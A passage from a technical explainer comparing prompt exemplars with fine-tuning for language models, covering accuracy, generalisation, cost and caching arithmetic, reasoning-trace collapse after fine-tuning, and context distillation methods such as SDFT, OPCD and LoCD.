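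Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 exemplars in the prompt, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning still scored higher in most models, and its lead grew with that number. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in only three of the models with about 7 billion parameters.

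This is good evidence that models learn a narrow pattern more accurately through fine-tuning than from exemplars. But the strings contain no questions or reasoning, and all the models were base models with at most 13 billion parameters. Exemplars also performed worst when the language used tokens that the models had rarely seen in pretraining, which is seldom a problem with solutions in ordinary English. In the ALFWorld comparison described earlier, which is closer to practical reasoning, the two approaches performed almost equally well.

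### Generalisation to new cases

Fine-tuning's advantage in the formal languages disappeared when the test language differed from the training language. Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the grammar's rules without showing the models any strings from the new versions. Both methods scored nearly the same on every version and did well only on the one with a single changed rule.

Mosbach and colleagues tested generalisation with sentence pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence implies the other. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". On average, fine-tuning beat exemplars by 8 to 12 percentage points in the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. In the largest model, exemplars beat fine-tuning by 2 points with one set of training data and matched it with the other. Some of the paper's more favourable results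 for fine-tuning depend on using accuracy on the difficult pairs to choose when to stop training. A developer would need labelled examples of such pairs to do this, though 50 were enough.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) examines how flexibly a model can use new information. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, including only an eighth of the data for the largest datasets. They then asked the model for conclusions that follow from the data but don't appear in it.

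One dataset gives each fictional celebrity's name before the description, and the test asks for the name from the description. Gemini answered almost every question correctly with the data in the prompt but almost none after fine-tuning, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. The training data also contained other celebrities in both orders, and the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as answers.

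The prompt also did better on invented comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and much better on syllogisms, where the model has to combine two statements into a third. The largest dataset was closer to real knowledge. It had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The prompt was moderately better there, with several exceptions:

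- Fine-tuning alone reversed some relations in the articles correctly, probably because other facts in them pointed to the same conclusion.
- The prompt had hardly any advantage when the data contained only one fact about a category, namely which larger category it belonged to.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on some questions, including syllogisms.
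- Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words clearly reduced accuracy with the prompt.

These tests are about facts. A model with the facts in its prompt can look them up as it answers, so its advantage may say little about learning to reason from exemplars. A small experiment in the appendix is more relevant. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure, similar to taking a derivative, that turns one formula into another. An exponential $b^x$ becomes $x^b$, $\sin$ becomes "meep", and a product $u \times v$ becomes $v \times u + u' \times v'$, where $u'$ and $v'$ are the transformed parts. For example:

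$$35^x \times \sin(x) \;\to\; \sin(x) \times 35^x + x^{35} \times \text{meep}(x)$$

The models saw some combinations of functions and had to transform others. Prompting with exemplars generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more exemplars changed little, while fine-tuning improved steadily with more data. New combinations were about as easy as familiar ones for both methods, so the methods differed in how much data they needed. The score measured overlap with the correct formula, so a model could get partial credit for copying the layout. Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

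### Adding inferences to the training data

If a model can draw conclusions from a prompt that it misses after fine-tuning, it can write them down before training. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they had a model rephrase and reverse individual statements, for example turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". Second, they put the whole training set in the prompt together with one document from it, and asked the model what followed from that document. They then added the new text to the original training data.

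Fine-tuning with the added inferences was about as accurate as the prompt on the celebrity dataset, and better on syllogisms and many questions about the invented categories. It also helped the smaller Gemini model. Writing the inferences takes computing time, but only once, and the fine-tuned model needs no long prompt afterwards.

The same idea was less successful for the invented procedure. Adding a note such as "This looks like a Exponential function multiplied by a Trigonometric function" before each answer helped with eight training examples, but less with four. Notes placed after the answer didn't produce the same gain, and notes from a language model, which Lampinen and colleagues hadn't tuned for the purpose, didn't either. The useful notes probably worked as short reasoning traces, which the fine-tuned model learned to write before answering. Self-distillation, covered in the next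 section, uses what a model can do with a better prompt more systematically.

### Number of examples

Experiments so far suggest that exemplars are more useful when examples are scarce, and that fine-tuning gains more from additional examples. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of written lessons with reinforcement learning.

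In their simulated physics puzzles, an agent places a red ball so that it sets other objects in motion and achieves a goal. Their method, HExA, has the agent experiment with practice puzzles. A language model then turns the successes and failures into a short list of strategies and common mistakes, which goes into the agent's prompt. Training-Free GRPO, described earlier, works in much the same way, but here the lessons come from experiments. Chandra and colleagues compared HExA with ordinary GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B, using 50 practice puzzles of each type:

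| Puzzle | Model alone | HExA | GRPO after equal practice | Practice GRPO needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to Earth | 3% | 23.3% | 20% | about 3.2 times as much |
| Two Body Problem | 0% | 12.0% | 6% | about 1.5 times as much |

HExA learned faster, but its lead didn't last long. The difference on Down to Earth is also small. If the test had 100 puzzles, a score around 20% would have a standard error of 4 points. "Equal practice" means an equal number of interactions with the puzzles, so the table doesn't show which method used fewer resources.

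Lessons can also improve a model that only its provider can train. With HExA, GPT-6 Astra's solve rates on the two hardest types of puzzle rose from 6% to 100% and from 0% to 76%.

### Cost per call and in total

Liu and colleagues estimated that answering a question with exemplars in GPT-3's prompt takes over 1,000 times as much computation as answering it with their fine-tuned T0. By their figures, fine-tuning T0 took as much computation as answering about 20 questions with GPT-3.

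Most of that difference has two sources, and only one of them is the exemplars. A typical prompt had 41 exemplars of 98 tokens each, followed by 103 tokens for the question and its possible answers. The exemplars therefore multiplied the input by

$$\frac{41 \times 98 + 103}{103} \approx 40.$$

The remaining factor of about 32 comes from GPT-3's greater size and from T0's design, in which each token passes through only half of the model. It would remain even with no exemplars in the prompt.

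For a comparison within one model, their rule of thumb is that training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading it. T-Few trained on 1,000 batches of 8 sequences of 103 tokens, or 824,000 tokens. Leaving out the exemplars saves 4,018 tokens per question, so the training would pay for itself after

$$\frac{3 \times 824{,}000}{4{,}018} \approx 615$$

questions. That is about 30 times as many as in the comparison with GPT-3, but still not many.

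Caching changes this calculation, but the provider has to store vectors for each token, and these take up a lot of space. Liu and colleagues calculate that 32 exemplars of 512 tokens each would need about 144 gigabytes for GPT-3, whereas the text itself fits in 66 kilobytes. This is probably one reason providers don't keep a cache for long.

Suppose a prompt contains 6,000 tokens of exemplars and the October 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply again: $3.00 per million input tokens, $3.75 to write them to the cache and $0.30 to read them from it. Let $T$ be the one-off training bill, $E$ the number of exemplar tokens and $c$ their average price per token. If $S$ is any extra charge per call for using a fine-tuned model, fine-tuning pays for itself after

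$$N^* = \frac{T}{E\,c - S}$$

calls. With an assumed training bill of $500 and no extra charge, the results are:

| Caching | Cost of exemplars per call | Calls to recover $500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0180 | about 28,000 |
| Exemplars in the cache for 90% of calls | $0.0039 | about 129,000 |
| Exemplars in the cache for every call | $0.0018 | about 278,000 |

The last row excludes the first write to the cache, which costs about two cents. Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input, so caching saves money only if the exemplars are already in the cache for more than about 22% of calls.

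The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of training. Liu and colleagues' training run took half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2. Even perfectly cached exemplars would cost more than that after about 1,100 calls. They would take 5.6 million calls to match the cost of a $10,000 reinforcement learning run, like those in the comparison with Training-Free GRPO. Cheaper tokens also favour exemplars. At $0.40 per million tokens, with the same discounts, every number of calls in the table would be 7.5 times as large.

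If the fine-tuned model carried an extra charge of $0.001 per call, the last figure in the table would rise from 278,000 to 625,000 calls. At $0.0018 or more, the charge would cancel the whole saving, and fine-tuning would never pay for itself.

### Why retrieval weakens caching

The cached vectors for a token depend on all the tokens before it, so the model can reuse the cache only up to the first difference between two prompts. Retrieving exemplars for each question usually puts that difference near the start, and the model has to process even the same exemplars again if their order changes.

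For example, let the 6,000 tokens consist of 12 exemplars with 500 tokens each:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Cost per call |
|---|---|
| All 12 fixed | $0.0018 |
| 10 fixed, then 2 retrieved | $0.0045 |
| 2 retrieved, then 10 fixed | $0.0180 |
| All 12 retrieved | $0.0180 |

The second and third rows contain the same exemplars, but putting the retrieved ones first makes the prompt four times as expensive. Full retrieval costs ten times as much as a fixed set, so it would have to improve accuracy noticeably to be worthwhile. The higher cost also makes fine-tuning pay off ten times sooner.

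### Speed of revision

A developer can edit an exemplar and use the new version in the next call, but correcting even one bad trace in the fine-tuning data requires another training run. That run may be short, and the new tests that either change requires often take longer.

Frequent revisions can also change which method is cheaper. A developer who retrains monthly at $500 each time spends $6,000 a year, which would pay for the cached exemplars in 3.3 million calls. Revising optimised exemplars also costs money, since a search like BRIDGE's takes 2,400 calls each time it selects a set.

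Exemplars are usually easier to move to a new model because they are only text. They may work less well there and need testing, but a trained adapter fits only the model it was made for. Mosbach and colleagues also point out that exemplars are easier to use for people without experience in training models. But small adapters, like exemplars, can let one model serve many tasks. T-Few's vectors take up 4.2 megabytes per task, and a single batch can contain questions from different tasks.

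### Damage to other abilities

Exemplars can worsen a model's output, but only while they or the text they influenced are in the prompt. Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the training data doesn't cover. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that reasoning models can stop writing reasoning traces after ordinary fine-tuning.

They trained four open reasoning models on chemistry questions. The target answers included an explanation, but not in the separate block where these models normally do their reasoning. There are two common ways to format such data: leave the reasoning block empty or omit it. Twist and colleagues then counted how often each model wrote a complete trace that wasn't empty. With each model's default format, the shares after training were:

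| Model | Chemistry | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | 45% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% |

Accuracy scores can hide this change. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept improving on chemistry, to between 50% and 57%, while their traces disappeared.

On GSM8K, which wasn't part of the training, Qwen3-8B answered 80% of questions correctly. It wrote a proper trace for 60% of the questions and got 98% of those right, so its accuracy on the other 40% must have been about 53%. The lack of a proper trace probably caused some of the errors in that 40%, but the model may also have skipped its reasoning on questions it would have got wrong anyway.

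Training on a model's default format didn't always preserve its traces better. Llama-R1-8B normally omits the block, but after training on data with an empty block, it still wrote proper traces for 71% of chemistry questions and all of the GSM8K questions. Qwen3-8B normally uses an empty block, but it kept its GSM8K traces better when the training data had no block.

A simple remedy is *loss masking*, which excludes some tokens from the training objective:

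$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Setting $m_t = 0$ for the empty reasoning block stops training from rewarding the model for leaving it empty. This kept most traces intact on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and preserved many more on chemistry. But Qwen3-8B peaked at 44–47% on chemistry this way, compared with 55% when trained on traces written by GPT-5-mini.

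Someone choosing between exemplars and fine-tuning will often already have reasoning traces, and can train on those instead of bare answers. This removes the most obvious cause of the collapse but doesn't always prevent it. Llama-R1-8B wrote proper traces almost every time after training on traces by GPT-5-mini. But Olmo-3-7B's share of proper traces on GSM8K fell to 22%, mostly because it left traces unfinished.

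All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, though Twist and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Qwen3-14B. They counted only whether a trace was present and complete, not whether it was sound. Developers who fine-tune a reasoning model should at least make the same count before and after training and test a few abilities that the training data doesn't cover.

### Conditions that favour each choice

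| Situation | Better first choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model already solves the task | Neither | Exemplars may lower accuracy, and training costs money |
| There are only a few good traces | Exemplars | They often work with less data |
| There are hundreds of traces, and new questions will resemble them | Fine-tuning | It gains more from additional examples |
| The model has to combine new facts in unfamiliar ways | The facts in the prompt, or fine-tuning with added inferences | Plain fine-tuning often misses conclusions that the data only implies |
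| The model is small | Fine-tuning | Small models often make poor use of long prompts |
| Only the provider can train the model | Exemplars | Fine-tuning isn't available |
| The task changes often | Exemplars | An edit takes effect on the next call |
| The task is stable and has millions of calls | Fine-tuning | The saving per call eventually exceeds the training bill |
| Each question needs different exemplars | Fine-tuning, if it is equally accurate | Retrieval loses most of the caching discount |
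| The training data for a reasoning model contains no traces | Exemplars | Ordinary fine-tuning can stop the model from writing traces |

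## Training a model to behave as if it still saw the exemplars

A developer with a good prompt can also use it to produce training data. *Context distillation* trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would with one. The teacher is the model with the exemplars in its prompt, and the student is the same model without them. After training, the developer no longer has to send the exemplars with every call.

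### From a prompt to trained parameters

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to replace a prompt of about 4,600 words. The prompt contained 14 conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate.

Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would be simpler, but it makes text that resembles the exemplars more probable, whereas the developer wants the text that would follow them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list gets better at counting, but it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

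Context distillation aims at that text directly. With $\theta_0$ for the original parameters, which stay fixed, and $\theta$ for the student's, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid D, x) \,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. At the start of training $\theta = \theta_0$, so the whole difference comes from the exemplars $D$. Training doesn't require correct answers for the inputs $x$. Askell and colleagues used a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions as inputs.

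The distilled models wrote about as little toxic text as the prompted ones, at least at the larger sizes. People who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so the distilled model seems to be slightly worse there.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the method to exemplars for a specific task. Incoder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had to turn questions into database queries:

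| Method | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, no training | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Exemplars in the prompt | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples | 13.4% | 18.9% |
| Context distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |

With eight examples, distillation preserved almost all of the prompt's benefit. It had an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because the model also trained on new questions it generated.

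The student can also learn to skip the reasoning trace. Snell and colleagues trained a small model to add eight-digit numbers step by step, and it reached 93% accuracy. They then trained a student on the final answers alone, and its accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to 95%. With a much larger general-purpose model, the same approach raised accuracy only from 1% to 17%, so the approach may not work well for harder reasoning.

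### The loss for one token

Take the question about the baker's rolls from the first section, and suppose that only three words could begin the answer. "The" starts a worked solution, "Let's" starts a chattier one, and "20" is the wrong answer. The probabilities here are invented, and the logarithms are to base 2, which gives the divergence in bits:

| Next word | Teacher, with exemplars | Student, without | Teacher × log(teacher / student) | Student × log(student / teacher) |
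|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| "Let's" | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| "20" | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | **0.5** | **0.6** |

Askell and colleagues use the *forward* divergence as their loss, which is 0.5 bits in this example. A training step changes each word's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is +0.4 for "The", −0.1 for "Let's" and −0.3 for "20". Ordinary fine-tuning on one answer sampled from the teacher would push the student towards a single word, and one time in ten that word would be "20".

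The last column gives the *reverse* divergence, 0.6 bits, which some newer methods use. The two divergences differ most when one model gives a word a probability near zero. If the teacher's probability for "20" fell to 0.001, that word alone would add about 3.5 bits to the reverse divergence but almost nothing to the forward one. The reverse divergence thus mainly penalises the student for favouring words that are unlikely under the teacher, and the forward divergence for missing words that are likely under it.

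### Training on the student's own attempts

Later tokens depend on the text before them, and either the teacher or the student can write that text. In *off-policy* distillation, the teacher writes the answer and the student learns to predict it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that the student therefore learns what to do only in situations that arise in the teacher's answers. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no training for what comes next and may drift further from what the teacher would write.

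Suppose a student goes wrong at one token in 10,000 and never recovers. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, an average of about 48 tokens come at or after the first mistake. In a trace of 2,000 tokens, the average is about 187, nearly four times as many. If the student recovered immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this argument to earlier work on imitation learning, which proved that the total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the length.

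*On-policy* distillation lets the student write the answer $y$ without the exemplars. The teacher then reads the same answer with the exemplars in view, and software compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid D, x, y_{<t})\bigr)\right].$$

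Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the student has written a wrong step, the loss now depends on how the teacher would continue from that step, so the student can learn to recover. This works only if the teacher can recover too. Song and Zheng cite maths experiments in which a teacher's continuations became less accurate as the student's text grew longer.

### A demonstration for each question

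Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use on-policy distillation to learn from demonstrations. For each training question, their method, SDFT, shows the teacher an expert's response to that question, then prompts it to write its own. Because the demonstration answers the training question itself, it isn't quite an exemplar in the usual sense.

On ToolAlpaca, where a model has to choose the right call to a software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% as the teacher, which is unsurprising because the teacher had just read the answer. Shenfeld and colleagues also checked 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces by hand and found them all valid, which is more reassuring. The teacher's output distribution stayed closer to the original model's than a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations did (a divergence of 0.68 nats compared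 with 1.26).

They compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. SDFT learned the new skills better, and its scores fell less on six general benchmarks. When one model learned the three skills in turn, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning damaged them. Some forgetting remained, and Song and Zheng point out that instruction-following got worse in the medical experiment.

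SDFT also helped with the disappearing traces described in the previous section. The medical data had no reasoning traces, and ordinary fine-tuning on it lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7% and responses still averaged 4,180 tokens. The teacher is a version of the same reasoning model, so it still produces long traces even when the demonstration is short.

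In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the end of its training data. Some of the test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year:

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
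| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

In the last row, the teacher saw both the article and an answer to the question. When it saw only the article, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%, below the share with ordinary fine-tuning. When it saw only the answer, the share was lower still. On-policy training therefore isn't enough by itself, and the benefit depends heavily on what the teacher sees.

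### Lessons and system prompts

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, distilled contexts that stay the same across many questions. Their method, OPCD, minimises the reverse divergence, which they approximate from the student's 256 most probable tokens at each position. Some contexts were lessons a model had written, without an answer key, about its own attempts at 30 problems. Others were system prompts that earlier work had optimised for medical questions and for detecting unsafe statements.

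They tested the lessons on maths problems and two puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. These results are for lessons that had performed best on validation questions:

| Task | Model | No context | Context in the prompt | Off-policy distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
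| Medical questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Unsafe statements | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The trained students did better than the prompted model they learned from, probably partly because they practised on questions that the prompted model never saw. But Ye and colleagues also saved a version of the student every two steps of a 50-step training run and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. The prompted model had no such versions to choose from, so the comparison favours training. OPCD's lead over off-policy distillation is less certain than it looks in the table, because each game had 128 test cases and the lead was only four cases on Frozen Lake and three on Sokoban.

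OPCD caused slightly less forgetting than off-policy distillation. After OPCD training on a randomly chosen set of Frozen Lake lessons, Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.1% on an instruction-following test, compared with 65.1% after off-policy distillation and 67.3% before training.

The teacher worked best when its parameters were frozen. When the student's current parameters also served as the teacher, accuracy on Sokoban was 18.8% instead of 53.9%. Shenfeld and colleagues saw similar instability and avoided it by using a slowly moving average of the student's parameters as the teacher.

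### Which parts of a context transfer

The form of the context affected accuracy before any training. On validation problems, Qwen3-8B scored 75.1% without earlier experience, 70.5% with raw traces from earlier problems in its prompt, and 77.4% with lessons extracted from such traces. The raw traces included wrong ones, which may explain part of the drop, but the drop is also consistent with the earlier experiments in which long exemplars harmed reasoning models. Training on the lessons raised the score to 79.7%.

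The context only has to help the teacher model. Lessons written by Qwen3-8B could make smaller Qwen3 models worse when placed in their prompts, but the smaller models improved when Qwen3-8B read the lessons and acted as their teacher.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, varied only what the teacher saw about each competition maths problem. The options were the full solution, the name of a suitable strategy, a general way of looking at the problem, the problem's category, and the final answer. These are average scores on three competition benchmarks:

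| Teacher's context | Average length | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 tokens | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 tokens | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| General view | 25 tokens | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 tokens | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

For the two larger models, a short hint worked at least as well as the full solution. A full solution may limit the teacher to one approach, which helps little if the student has taken another. The smallest model did best with the full solution, perhaps because it couldn't work out the steps from a hint.

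The differences are small, and each score comes from whichever saved version of the student did best on that benchmark. When Tian and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with three random seeds, the general view and the category beat the full solution by an average of 0.7 and 1.0 points respectively for the 4B model, and by 0.3 and 0.5 points for the 8B model. There was practically no difference for the smallest model.

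The students gained surprisingly much when the teacher saw only a category, which a student could often guess from the problem. The teacher had another advantage in every condition, because its prompt used Qwen3's reasoning mode and the student's didn't. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained without hints, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from them.

The full solution changed the teacher's predictions the most at every model size, but it wasn't the best context for the two larger models. A developer therefore can't choose the best context by how much it changes the teacher's predictions.

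Shenfeld and colleagues' results with news facts seem to show the opposite, since the fullest context worked best. The difference is probably that a capable model can work out a solution from a hint about the method, but it can't work out the details of an earthquake it has never read about.

### Behaviour the student never produces

On-policy distillation has its own weakness, which Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*. They sorted maths problems by how often the untrained student solved them in 128 attempts. On-policy distillation worked better than off-policy distillation on problems the student solved more than 60% of the time. On problems the student never solved, on-policy training barely helped, although the teacher's context was useful and off-policy training produced a large improvement.

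This is because the teacher only scores text the student has written. Suppose the student gives each correct token of an unfamiliar phrase a probability of 10%. It then writes the first four correctly in one attempt out of 10,000, so the fifth gets almost no useful training at first. Hao and colleagues tested this with invented facts whose answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. With on-policy training, the student learned the short answers first and the longest ones last, while with off-policy training it learned all of them quickly.

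Their remedy, LoCD, combines the two approaches:

1. The student attempts a task and receives feedback, such as a reference solution or an error message.
2. The same model reads the attempt and the feedback, marks the passage where the attempt went wrong, and writes a short hint for it.
3. The teacher sees the hint and rewrites only that passage, starting from the student's own text.
4. The student trains on the rewritten passage without seeing the hint.

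With Qwen3-8B, its long reasoning mode switched off, the results were:

| Method | Maths, eight tests | Code | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.8% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| Off-policy (TRD) | 41.1% | 14.6% | 43.4% | 18.4% |
| On-policy (OPCD) | 42.4% | 13.7% | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| LoCD | 48.0% | 17.2% | 52.4% | 33.1% |

WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld is the simulated household from earlier sections. The maths gain was much smaller for another model, Falcon3-10B, which rose to 23.3% with LoCD and 21.9% with TRD.

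All three parts of the method seem to matter. Results got worse when the teacher started at a random point, when it saw the whole raw experience instead of a hint, and when it rewrote everything after the mistake. As with Ye and colleagues' lessons, a short hint was more useful than the raw experience it came from.

### Limits

Context distillation can only transfer what the teacher does with the context in view. Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's score as a rough upper limit for the student, and practice on new questions seems to raise that limit only a little. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry test, SDFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four with a 7-billion model, but did worse with a 3-billion model, which made poor use of demonstrations. They also struggled to turn an ordinary model into one that writes long reasoning traces.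 The same limit applies when the teacher is a separate model, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that such a teacher must offer abilities that the student's training didn't cover. It makes sense to test the exemplars in the prompt first, because if they don't help there, there is little to distil.

The evidence for exemplars with reasoning traces is also indirect. Newer experiments trained models to behave as if they still saw lessons, hints or answers to the same question in the prompt. None of them did this with a current reasoning model and a fixed set of worked solutions to other problems.

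On-policy distillation requires access to the model's parameters and next-token probabilities. Someone who can only use a provider's fine-tuning service can still collect answers written with the exemplars and train on them without the exemplars, much as Didolkar and colleagues did with their behaviour handbook. This is off-policy training and has the drawbacks described above. On-policy training also takes more computation and time. SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long.

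Finally, distillation preserves the side effects of a context after the context is removed. The student models trained by Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Excluding the first few tokens from the loss mostly fixed this, but that may not work for a biased or harmful habit, which could appear anywhere in an answer. As with any fine-tuning, deleting a bad exemplar after training doesn't undo its effect.

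More training can overwrite what a student has learned, but it doesn't always work as intended. Snell and colleagues taught a model to perform a different task for each of four index numbers, then swapped the numbers between tasks and trained it again. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the text mostly determined which task the model performed, regardless of the number. Mixing the texts across numbers fixed this. A safer way to remove a bad exemplar is to keep a copy of the original parameters and repeat the distillation from them without that exemplar.
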